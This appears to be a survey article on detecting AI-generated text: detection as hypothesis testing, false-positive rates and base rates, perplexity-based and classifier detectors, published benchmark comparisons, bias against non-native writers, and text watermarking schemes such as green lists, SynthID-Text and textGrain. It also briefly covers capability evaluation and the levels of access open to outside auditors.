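# Tools for detecting AI use, training data and capabilities from outside

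## What the tools try to infer and how their errors are counted

AI systems now write essays, screen job applicants and produce working software, and the companies behind the strongest ones publish little about how they built them. People outside those companies often need to know whether an AI system produced a particular text, picture or decision, whether a developer trained its model on particular material, and what a model can do. Researchers and companies have built tools to answer each question. Nearly all of these tools infer the answer, because outsiders can't see how a writer produced a text or what is on a developer's private servers.

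Teachers ask the first question every term. A history professor at Adelphi University accused a first-year student, Orion Newby, of handing in an AI-generated essay. *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat* reported that the essay had received a score of 100 percent from the AI detector of Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism-checking software. Newby sued, and in January 2026 a judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to expunge his record, Newsday reported. The judge based the ruling on how the university had handled the evidence, finding that it never meaningfully addressed contrary AI-detection results Newby had submitted, according to a summary by the law firm LCW. Publishers ask the same question. *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (Duke, 2026) reported that a doctoral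 student lost the contract after an editor alleged that AI had written portions of the book.

The second question matters to authors and other rights holders, who want to know whether a developer used their work, and to anyone who relies on test scores. Developers use GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, to compare models. When one research team wrote a new set of matching difficulty, some models scored much lower on it, which suggests that their training data included the original problems. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) describe this case in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a survey of technical tools for governing AI.

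Regulators and buyers ask the third question. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Companies also try out a model before they adopt it.

Reuel and colleagues sort the field into a grid of capacities, such as assessment, access and verification, and targets, such as data, models and deployment. Detecting AI-generated content and checking training data both fall under verification, which means confirming or refuting a definite claim. Capability testing falls under assessment, which means finding out what a system is like.

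### What a language model computes

Many tools for text use quantities that a language model computes as it works. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities together are called the next-token distribution. The system picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

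Entropy measures how much real choice the model has at a step. If p(v) is the probability of token v, then

entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all possible tokens.

The next-token entropy is close to zero after "The capital of France is", because one token has nearly all the probability, and high after "My favourite", because hundreds of continuations are plausible.

Perplexity measures how surprising a finished text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token in light of the tokens before it,

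perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(i) ).

If a model gave every token in a passage a probability of one quarter, the passage's perplexity would be 4, the same as if there were four equally likely options for each token. The probabilities and the perplexity both depend on the model, so the same passage can have a low perplexity under one model and a high one under another.

A passage can have low perplexity under a model because a similar model wrote it, because the model saw it in training, or because it is conventional prose. Low perplexity can therefore be evidence of AI authorship or of inclusion in the training data, but in either case the passage may simply be conventional.

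### Detection as a hypothesis test

The first two questions have yes-or-no answers once their terms are defined, so a tester can treat them as standard statistical hypothesis tests. The tester starts with a null hypothesis, which is presumed true unless there is enough evidence against it. Here, that is "a person wrote this essay" or "the developer did not train on this book". The tool gives each item a score, and the tester chooses a threshold and flags every item that scores above it.

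Choosing the threshold honestly takes a null distribution, the spread of scores that the tool gives when the null hypothesis is true. If 1% of human essays score above 0.8, then a threshold of 0.8 will wrongly flag 1% of human essays of that kind. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, set out audits of AI systems in these terms, with two rates that describe any such test:

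false-positive rate = P(flag, given that the null hypothesis is true)

true-positive rate = P(flag, given that the null hypothesis is false)

The miss rate is the share of actual positives that the tool fails to flag, so a true-positive rate of 90% means a miss rate of 10%.

A good null distribution can be hard to find. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used web pages that 30 crawls had collected between 2019 and 2021. Capable language models did not exist yet, so every flag on those pages was a false positive. This gives a clean false positive rate for web pages of that period, but it is a less reliable guide to other text, such as school essays from 2026. The designer of a watermark, a hidden signal in generated text, can often calculate the null distribution instead of collecting it. Someone testing whether a book was in the training data often has no comparable set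 of books that the developer certainly left out.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. GPTZero, a commercial detector, labels a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a low false-positive rate for its "AI" label. When the researchers also counted "Mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence, the rate rose about tenfold. A quoted error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which labels and confidence levels counted as a flag.

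Better software can reduce both errors, but only up to a point. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that knows exactly how likely every possible text is from a human source and from an AI source. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest average error that even this detector can reach is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sources produce texts with identical probabilities to 1 when no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.9 the floor is 5%. A longer text may contain more evidence and so lower the floor, but a cleverer classifier can't. Schnell adds that there is no single distribution of human writing in the first place. A schoolchild under exam conditions and a scientist writing in a second language produce different prose, so a false-positive rate from one group may be badly wrong for another.

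The choice of null hypothesis also determines who carries the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare it to a legal presumption, which stands unless a challenger overturns it. Failing to overturn the null hypothesis does not confirm it. For example, an essay passing a detector does not prove that a person wrote it, because the detector may have missed AI-generated text.

### Why a good average can hide a bad detector

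Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with one number, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax.

The AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use to accuse someone. An accuser needs a false-positive rate of perhaps 1% or less, which covers only a hundredth of the width of the ROC graph. A detector that caught nothing at false-positive rates up to 1% and everything above that would still have an AUC of 0.99.

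Real detectors show a milder form of this. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, took 1,800 human texts from news, fiction and the web, and had four language models each write a matching text from scratch and also rewrite the human original. FastDetectGPT, a detector that works from token probabilities, had an AUC of 0.990 on the from-scratch texts and caught 91.2% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. On the rewritten texts its AUC was still 0.874, but it caught only 30.8% of them at the same false-positive rate. Ranking detectors by AUC can also put them in the wrong order. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, had a slightly lower AUC than FastDetectGPT on the from-scratch texts (0.983) but caught slightly more of them at that false-positive rate (93.5%).

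Whether 30.8% counts as a failure depends on the rule being enforced. A school might forbid students from handing in an AI-written essay but let them use AI to polish their own. Schnell describes writers who take only an outline or grammar corrections from an AI system, and others who rebuild every paragraph of an AI draft. The single label "AI-written" fits none of them well. Measured error rates also depend on how AI text is defined, so anyone interpreting them has to settle the definition first. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) found that even Pangram, a commercial detector trained to keep false positives low, had a high false-positive rate under some definitions.

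### From an error rate to a verdict

A false-positive rate of 1% means that a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays. A teacher with a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is that AI wrote it. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common AI-written essays are, so a 1% false-positive rate does not mean that a flagged student is 99% likely to be guilty.

If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, a detector with a 90% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 90 of the 100 AI essays and 99 of the 9,900 human essays. About 48% of the flags (90 of 189) would be correct, so a teacher who acted on every flag would accuse more innocent students than guilty ones.

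Now suppose that AI wrote 10% of the essays. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, and about 91% of the flags are right. The detector has not changed at all. In general, with a base rate b,

share of flags that are right = (b × true-positive rate) / (b × true-positive rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate).

The formula also shows that when AI essays are rare, lowering the false-positive rate improves the accuracy of flags more than catching more AI essays does. In the population with 1% AI essays, a detector that caught all of them, with the same 1% false-positive rate, would still be right in only about half its flags. If it still caught 90% of them but had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 90% of its flags would be right. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays but has a 5% false-positive rate. At the same 1% base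 rate, only about 16% of its flags are right.

Nobody knows the base rate exactly, and it differs between a teacher who scans a whole class and one who has other reasons to check a single essay. A flag is best used to update the odds of AI authorship. It multiplies the prior odds by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 90 here.

Detectors can disagree about a text, as they apparently did over Newby's essay. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compared two detectors and found that AI-generated texts that were easy for one to detect tended to be easy for the other. Detectors like these disagree about AI text less often than they would if their errors were independent, so a split verdict is weaker evidence of AI use than multiplying their published error rates would imply.

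The percentage a detector displays can also mislead. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled score, the estimated share of sentences that look machine-made, or a rank within a reference collection. It is not necessarily the probability that AI wrote the essay. Even a sound probability about the text would not establish what the student did or whether the rules forbade it.

### Why capability testing differs

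A capability test estimates a quantity, such as the share of a set of programming tasks that a model completes, and the estimate depends on how hard the tester tries. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks from a bare prompt and 70% once the tester adds software tools and allows several attempts. Both measurements are correct, but the model may be able to solve more than 70%. Specialists call the work of drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation".

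Tests of behaviour give only a lower bound on a model's abilities. Completing a task under fair conditions shows that the model can do it, but when a model fails, Reuel and colleagues note, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. Even the lower bound may be too high if the answers were in the training data, because a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. Outside testers also seldom get more than a few weeks with a model, and often get only days, with a fraction of the developer's computing budget, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

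A regulator can still turn the estimate into a yes-or-no question by setting a limit and asking whether the model exceeds it. But the chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model then depends on the tester's skill, and it can't be measured from past examples the way a detector's false-positive rate can be measured from old web pages.

### What an outsider can see

The presumption behind a test also affects how much evidence the auditor gets. Cen and Alur point out that a developer has no incentive to hand over more evidence if the auditor presumes compliance, but has a strong incentive to do so if the auditor presumes noncompliance.

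*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four main levels of access. The table lists the tools that each level permits.

| Access level | What the outsider sees | Tools it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | The model's answers to the outsider's own queries | Capability tests, hand-written attacks, attempts to make the model reproduce training text |
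| Token probabilities (a form of "grey-box") | Also the probabilities behind each answer | Also perplexity under the model in question, and training-data tests that use it |
| Model weights ("white-box") | Also the model's full internal numbers | Also further training, study of internal mechanisms, stronger automated attacks |
| Developer's internal records ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Direct search of the training data, checks on the developer's methods, better-aimed tests |

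Each of the first three levels includes the ones above it. The fourth is separate, so an auditor could have the records without the weights. A detector for finished text needs none of the four, since it can run on its own model.

Cen and Alur defend outputs-only access as the minimum for any audit, because it gives evidence about the system that people will use. Casper and colleagues think it is far too little for a rigorous audit, since rare failures and dormant abilities can escape any practical number of queries. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more, which narrows the disagreement. Even a developer's records can mislead an auditor about training data. Reuel and colleagues observe that a developer could present a clean dataset after training the model on a different one.

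Outsiders mostly have to rely on the top row. *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or model internals, and that developers decided what access they got. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for outside testers, from queries with minimal information to full weights with comprehensive information. It ties these levels to the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for.

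## Judging a single text by its style and predictability

A post-hoc detector judges a finished text without relying on a mark added during generation. One kind measures how predictable the text is to a language model. The other is a classifier, a program trained on many labelled examples to tell human text from AI text. Today's leading commercial detectors are classifiers, but predictability scores came first. They help explain the best-known failure of early detectors, which was flagging essays by people writing in a second language as AI-generated.

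Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote a text is highly unreliable, with many errors in both directions, according to Hao (2026) in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) used Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, as a detector on human texts that AI changed in steps. On news articles, Haiku's accuracy was 91.9% for the untouched originals and 27.3% after the eighth step.

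### Measuring predictability

A language model mostly picks tokens that it gives a high probability, so its text tends to have low perplexity. The simplest detector computes a text's perplexity with its own model and flags anything below a threshold.

Judging a text by its perplexity alone fails because perplexity depends on the prompt, which the detector does not have. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Anyone who knows the prompt expects both words, but a detector that has only the answer computes a high perplexity because "capybara" rarely appears near "astrophysicist". The answer's perplexity was above the averages for both human and machine text, so a plain perplexity test would have labelled it human.

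Perplexity alone can be useless for detecting AI text. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports results for texts from six models in a set built on news articles. Plain log-likelihood, which is perplexity on a different scale, had an average AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

*DetectGPT* (2023) tried a different comparison. It asked whether a text was more probable than slightly altered versions of itself. The method has three steps:

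1. Use a second model to make many small rewrites of the text.
2. Compute the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite.
3. Subtract the average for the rewrites from the figure for the original, and flag the text if the difference is large.

In symbols, with x for the text and x̃ for a rewrite,

score = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃).

DetectGPT relies on a model's own text being near a local peak of probability, where almost any change makes it less probable. Human text usually isn't near such a peak, so rewriting it lowers its probability less. DetectGPT beat the best earlier method of this type by more than 0.1 in AUC on machine-written news articles, but it used the model that had written the text, which an outsider often can't identify or run. It was also slow, since it had to score every rewrite. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoided the rewrites by comparing each token with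 the model's alternatives at the same point. Its results depend on the test set: its average AUC was 0.67 in the DetectZoo comparison, but Perrone and Romano measured 0.99 on texts that models wrote from scratch.

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues developed, deals with the capybara problem by dividing. It runs two closely related language models over the text and computes

score = log-perplexity of the text under model 1 / log-cross-perplexity of models 1 and 2.

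The log-cross-perplexity is

−(1/N) Σ p₁(v) log p₂(v), summed over all N positions and all possible tokens v,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to token v at that position. It measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other, and so how surprising a machine's continuation would normally be at that point. A strange topic raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Human text scores around 1 on average and machine text lower, and the developers put the threshold at 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73, a clear flag.

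In its developers' own tests on news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. But it can mistake well-known human writing for machine output, because it measures whether a language model could easily have produced a text, and a model can easily produce text it has memorized. The US Constitution scored 0.76, deep in the machine range, and three of the 11 famous texts the developers tried fell below the threshold for being classed as machine-written.

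Results on newer models conflict. Binoculars did well on the from-scratch texts in Perrone and Romano's test. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested Binoculars on text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast in *GPTZero*, the company's technical report on its own detector. At the same false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 41.9% of the essays and none of the scientific abstracts. GPTZero sells a competing product and ran Binoculars on a different pair of models from the one Binoculars' developers chose, so I would not consider this a fair test of the method. But the report's explanation is reasonable: these detectors rely on old, freely available models, whose predictions may no longer resemble what the newest systems write.

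Newer statistical methods try to extract more information from the same probabilities. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that stock phrases such as "we propose an efficient framework" are highly predictable whoever writes them, and that averaging over the whole text lets these phrases obscure the rest. They looked at the 15% of tokens in each text that were least predictable. On one set of news texts, these tokens were about 9.7 times as probable in AI text as in human text, compared with only 1.4 times for the predictable tokens. Their detector therefore scores only the least predictable tokens.

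### Training a classifier

A classifier learns the differences from examples, so its quality depends largely on which examples its makers choose. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company trained its detector:

1. They gathered about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier and set 4 million of them aside for testing.
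2. For each human text in a first training set, they had a language model write a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. The mirror of a restaurant review, for example, is a review of the same restaurant with the same number of stars. The classifier then can't succeed by learning which topics AI systems favour.
3. They trained a first classifier on roughly 360,000 texts.
4. They ran it over the remaining human documents and collected the ones that it wrongly flagged.
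5. They added those texts and new AI mirrors of them to the training set, retrained, and repeated the last two steps until the classifier stopped improving.

The fourth step matters most. Most human texts are so easy to recognize that a classifier soon stops learning from them, and adding random examples never raised Pangram's accuracy above 98%. The classifier learns more from the human texts it wrongly flagged, because they resemble machine writing. By the company's own measurement, this step cut the false-positive rate on the held-out documents from 2.29% to 0.02%. Those documents came from the same collections as the training data, so the figure applies to writing similar to that data.

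GPTZero began as a perplexity-based tool, but Adam and colleagues describe its 2026 version as a deep-learning classifier. It labels the whole document and scores each sentence. Its Mixed label separates texts that are partly AI-written from ones the detector can't place. The company also changes low-confidence AI and Mixed results to Human, because a false accusation does more harm than a miss, so a Human label can mean only that the evidence of AI use was weak.

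Hao notes that classifiers that learn directly from raw text work largely as black boxes, so accused students can't easily examine why their essay was flagged. Their accuracy may also fall sharply on new essay topics, genres or language models.

### The theoretical limit and the reply to it

However good a classifier is, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text limits what it can do. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that for any detector,

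AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At every threshold, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV, so the best possible curve starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. The formula is the area under that curve.

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At that TV and a false-positive rate of 1%, even the best possible detector would catch at most 21% of AI texts. To catch 90% at the same false-positive rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

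The same paper argues that as language models get better at imitating people, TV will shrink and detection will get harder. This doesn't follow from the theorem alone, but also requires the assumption that progress in AI brings AI text closer to human text. In the paper's experiments, the estimated TV between human web text and the output of GPT-2, an early language model, fell as the model got larger. But the paper acknowledges that the true TV for real writing is extremely hard to estimate.

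Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector doesn't have to settle for one small sample. If it has n independent texts that all come from the same source, then for large n the TV between the two possible collections is roughly

1 − exp(−nC),

where C is a measure of difference called the Chernoff information, and is above zero whenever the two sources differ at all. TV then approaches 1 as n grows, and the limit on AUC rises with it.

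Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts, and nothing else distinguishes them. The TV between AI and human writing is then 0.2 for a single post and about 0.69 for 25 independent posts, which raises the limit on AUC from 0.68 to 0.95. The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the single-post value, so halving that value quadruples the number of posts needed.

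Both results are correct, and which matters more depends on the case. A moderator who suspects that a social media account is a bot may have thousands of posts, while a teacher often has one essay. A longer essay contains more evidence, but its sentences share a topic and style, so they usually add less than independent samples would.

### Independent tests

The theory doesn't establish how much human and AI texts differ today, so the difference has to be measured. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an older open-source detector built on the RoBERTa model. The study used 1,992 human texts from before 2020: novel excerpts, news articles, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four language models, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote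 a counterpart to every text.

The table shows how the results changed with length. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, followed by the share of Claude Opus 4's texts that the detector missed.

| Detector | Amazon reviews (about 80 words) | News (about 460 words) | Novel excerpts (about 970 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.1% / 0.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% / 1.5% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 0.3% / 0.2% |
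| GPTZero | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.5% / 3.2% |
| RoBERTa | 30.6% / 25.5% | 77.8% / 5.7% | 53.2% / 3.2% |

The commercial detectors did well on all three, and generally better on longer texts. The open-source detector, trained on GPT-2 output, was useless.

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre after seeing the scores. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and an ordinary user would not know to switch between them. With a threshold of 0.5 for all texts, Pangram flagged none of the human texts and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on the model. At the same threshold, Originality.ai wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human texts but missed up to 37% of AI texts.

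The detectors did worse on passages of under 50 words. Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% in one genre and GPTZero's 3.3%. GPTZero's AUC fell as low as 0.78 for some combinations of genre and model, while Pangram's stayed above 0.96. Originality.ai returned an error for some of these passages.

Jabarian and Imas also propose comparing detectors under a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate an institution will accept. A school might choose 0.5%, while a website that filters spam might accept 5%. The institution sets each detector's threshold to stay under the cap on relevant human texts, then compares how much AI text each one misses. Pangram was the only detector that met a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. Even at a cap of 0.01%, it missed only about 1% of the texts from most of the models.

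That last cap is stricter than the data can support. With 1,992 human texts, a cap of 0.01% allows no false positives. But a detector that makes no errors on n texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 0.15% here. A university that used such a detector on 100,000 human-written essays could wrongly flag about 150 of them.

### Imitation and rewriting

Jabarian and Imas had the models write ordinary counterparts to human texts, but a person who wants to avoid detection may ask for something less ordinary. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested this in 2026 by having models imitate particular authors.

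The researchers collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, written before 2022 and split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. They showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by each author and asked each model for a new piece in the same style. They also had the models write on matching topics from a basic prompt that didn't mention any author. This gave 297 imitations and 297 basic texts.

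| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Basic AI texts missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. This may be partly because scientific prose is full of the stock phrases that Guo and colleagues describe. Fiction was the easiest genre, with miss rates of 1% to 5%. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" label as a miss. If it had counted that label as a catch, the miss rate on imitations would have been 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero.

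No detector's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV, so Pangram's results imply a TV close to 1 for the basic texts and at least about 0.9 for the imitations, allowing for sampling error. AI text of this length is therefore still very far from the TV of 0.2 at which detection becomes hopeless. But imitation does seem to make AI text harder to distinguish from human text, as the pessimists predicted.

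This mainly affects how to interpret a negative result. If Pangram doesn't flag a text, the odds that AI wrote it fall by a factor of about ten if the suspected AI text is an imitation like these, and by far more if it came from a basic prompt. A teacher usually doesn't know which of the two to suspect.

Rewriting tools that promise to make AI text look human can cause larger drops in detection. When Jabarian and Imas put their AI texts through one such tool, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer texts. GPTZero's own test, reported by Adam and colleagues, produced the opposite ranking. Of 1,000 rewritten texts, GPTZero missed 6.5%, Originality.ai 42.7% and Pangram 50.3%. The two tests used different rewriting tools and different versions of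 the detectors, and GPTZero had trained its detector on output from the same rewriting services it used in its test. The independent result deserves more weight, but neither test is a good guide to how a detector would handle a rewriting tool its makers have never seen.

### Polished drafts and non-native writers

Many people write their own text and then have AI correct it. GPTZero labels such text "Polished", but its classification scheme puts that label under AI, next to text that AI wrote entirely. In the company's own test on 4,631 polished human texts, the detector labelled 90% correctly, 5% as plain AI and 4% as human. The company discards texts with very light or very heavy edits when it builds its collection of polished texts. If it did the same for the test, the test left out many of the hardest cases.

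Hao sees no generally applicable method for reliably identifying AI drafts that a person has edited. Standardized exams are a partial exception because their essay questions are fixed. An examiner can generate many AI essays for each question, perhaps 200, and look for long stretches that overlap with a candidate's submission. For schools, Jabarian and Imas suggest a strict cap on false positives, so that a detector is unlikely to flag a student who only used AI to correct grammar. With such a cap, more essays written entirely by AI go undetected.

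Detectors can also mistake non-native English writers' unaided work for AI output. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. They made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The 18 essays had markedly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays, which suggests that limited vocabulary triggered the flags. Schnell reports that when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average false-positive rate fell to about 12%.

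Later detectors seem to do much better, at least in their makers' tests. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, both in their original form and with corrected grammar. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by younger English learners, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. They had about 165,000 texts by English learners available for training, so an improvement is plausible. But these results date from 2024, and neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI reported separate results for non-native writers. An institution with many such students would do well to test its detector on essays they wrote under supervision before relying on it.

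Expert readers are another option. In research cited by Jabarian and Imas, people who often use ChatGPT for writing detected AI text accurately. Jabarian and Imas doubt, though, that expert readers can keep up with the volume of text.

### Evidence from the writing process

All of these methods infer how a text was written from the text alone. A record of the writing process is more direct evidence. Hao, who works at ETS, the organization behind the TOEFL, says a computer-based exam can record keystrokes, pauses and revisions. People usually write in bursts, stop to think, and go back to change things. These patterns are largely missing when someone pastes in an AI-written essay. Someone who retypes an essay from another source also leaves an unusual pattern, because they are transcribing instead of composing. Hao cites studies that used such features to successfully distinguish composition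 from copying, and others that identified from typing rhythm whether the same person had written an earlier text.

This works best in a supervised exam, where the software records everything from the start. For work done at home, drafts and a document's version history give a rougher record of the writing. They can support a student's account, but their absence proves little, since many honest writers keep no drafts.

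Detector companies advise against relying on a score alone. Emi and Spero, for example, strongly discourage using Pangram as the sole judge of academic misconduct. Orion Newby, who won his case against Adelphi University, had responded to Turnitin's score with AI-detection results that contradicted it. A keystroke log or a full set of drafts would have been stronger evidence than a second detector, because detectors tend to misjudge the same texts.

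## Watermarks in generated text

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer's software adds as the model chooses its words. Anyone with the secret key can test for it later. The designer can, at least in theory, calculate the distribution of test scores for unmarked text instead of estimating it from human texts. The method works only if the developer takes part. A watermark detector finds only marks made with its own key, so it can't distinguish a person's writing from the output of another company's model.

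### The green list

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. It favours some tokens over others at every step:

1. A hash function combines the secret key with the preceding token and produces a number that looks random.
2. That number selects a share γ of the model's vocabulary as the "green list". The list changes with the preceding token.
3. The software raises the model's raw score for every green token by a fixed amount, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

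Suppose the green tokens at some step have a combined probability of 25%. Raising their raw scores by 2 increases that to 71%. But if a token that isn't green has a probability of 99%, the same boost raises the green tokens' share only from 1% to 7%, so the expected token still appears 93% of the time.

The detector doesn't need the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position from the key and the text, then counts how many tokens are green. For a text of T tokens, of which s are green,

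z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In unmarked text, each token has a chance γ of being green, so γT is the expected count of green tokens and the denominator is the count's standard deviation. With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, unmarked text should have about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. If the detector counts 80, then z = 30/6.12, or about 4.9. Roughly one in two million unmarked passages would score that high, if the tokens behave like independent draws.

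The z-score grows with the square root of the text's length. A text of 50 tokens with the same 40% share of green tokens has a z-score of about 2.4, barely above the 2.33 needed for a false-positive rate of 1%.

Because the scheme changes the model's probabilities, it can make the writing slightly worse. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the usual effect as a modest rise in perplexity. It also cites a study in which marking every token of generated code made more programs fail their tests. Marking only the high-entropy tokens largely fixed this.

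### Choosing with keyed random numbers

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI, proposed a way to leave the probabilities alone in 2022. A system needs random numbers to choose among plausible tokens anyway, so Aaronson's scheme derives them from the key. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, set out the method:

1. The key and the last few tokens give every candidate token v a number R(v) between 0 and 1 that looks random.
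2. The software outputs the token with the largest value of R(v)^(1/p(v)), where p(v) is the model's probability for that token.

Say the model has written "The soup was" and gives "hot" a probability of 0.6 and "warm" 0.4. If R is 0.5 for "hot" and 0.8 for "warm", the values are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32 and 0.8^(1/0.4) = 0.57, so "warm" wins. Across all possible keys, "hot" would win exactly 60% of the time.

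The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). Here "warm" scores −ln(0.2), or 1.6. Tokens in unmarked text were chosen without the key, so their scores average 1. Marked text averages more because winning tokens tend to have a high R. The average is 1.5 for tokens that the model gave a probability of one half, and about 2.1 for those it gave one quarter. For a token with a probability of 1, the average is 1, the same as for unmarked text.

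In the plain form of the scheme, the key determines every choice, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Meta's first watermark, TextSeal, restored some variety by switching at random between two keys. Its detector can't identify which key produced a given token, so it has to average the scores from both. Sander and colleagues at Meta calculate that this reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2.

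### SynthID-Text and textGrain

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a small tournament. The software draws several candidates from the next-token distribution, such as "hot", "hot", "warm" and "mild", and uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each one a value. It then compares the candidates in pairs, and the one with the higher value in each pair advances to the next round. More rounds make the mark stronger, but the tournament has no effect if all the candidates are the same token. The detector recomputes the values for the tokens in a text, and marked text scores higher because the tournaments favored tokens with higher values.

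OpenAI's textGrain limits how much of each choice the key may control. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe how it generates one token:

1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the vocabulary into blocks. They also fill a table with random-looking scores, with one row for each block and several columns.
2. The software looks for a joint distribution over blocks and columns that gives as much probability as possible to cells with high scores. Every block must keep the total probability that the model gave it, and every column must be equally likely.
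3. The key selects a column. The software then draws a block from that column and a token from that block, using fresh random numbers.

The search in step 2 must also satisfy

D ≤ β × H,

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, D measures how much the column reveals about the block, and β is the "entropy budget", a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the column reveals nothing and there is no watermark. At β = 0.25 the key can settle at most a quarter of the model's uncertainty. The rest stays random, so the same prompt can still get different answers. The detector looks up the table score behind each token and adds up the results much as Aaronson's does.

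### What "distortion-free" promises

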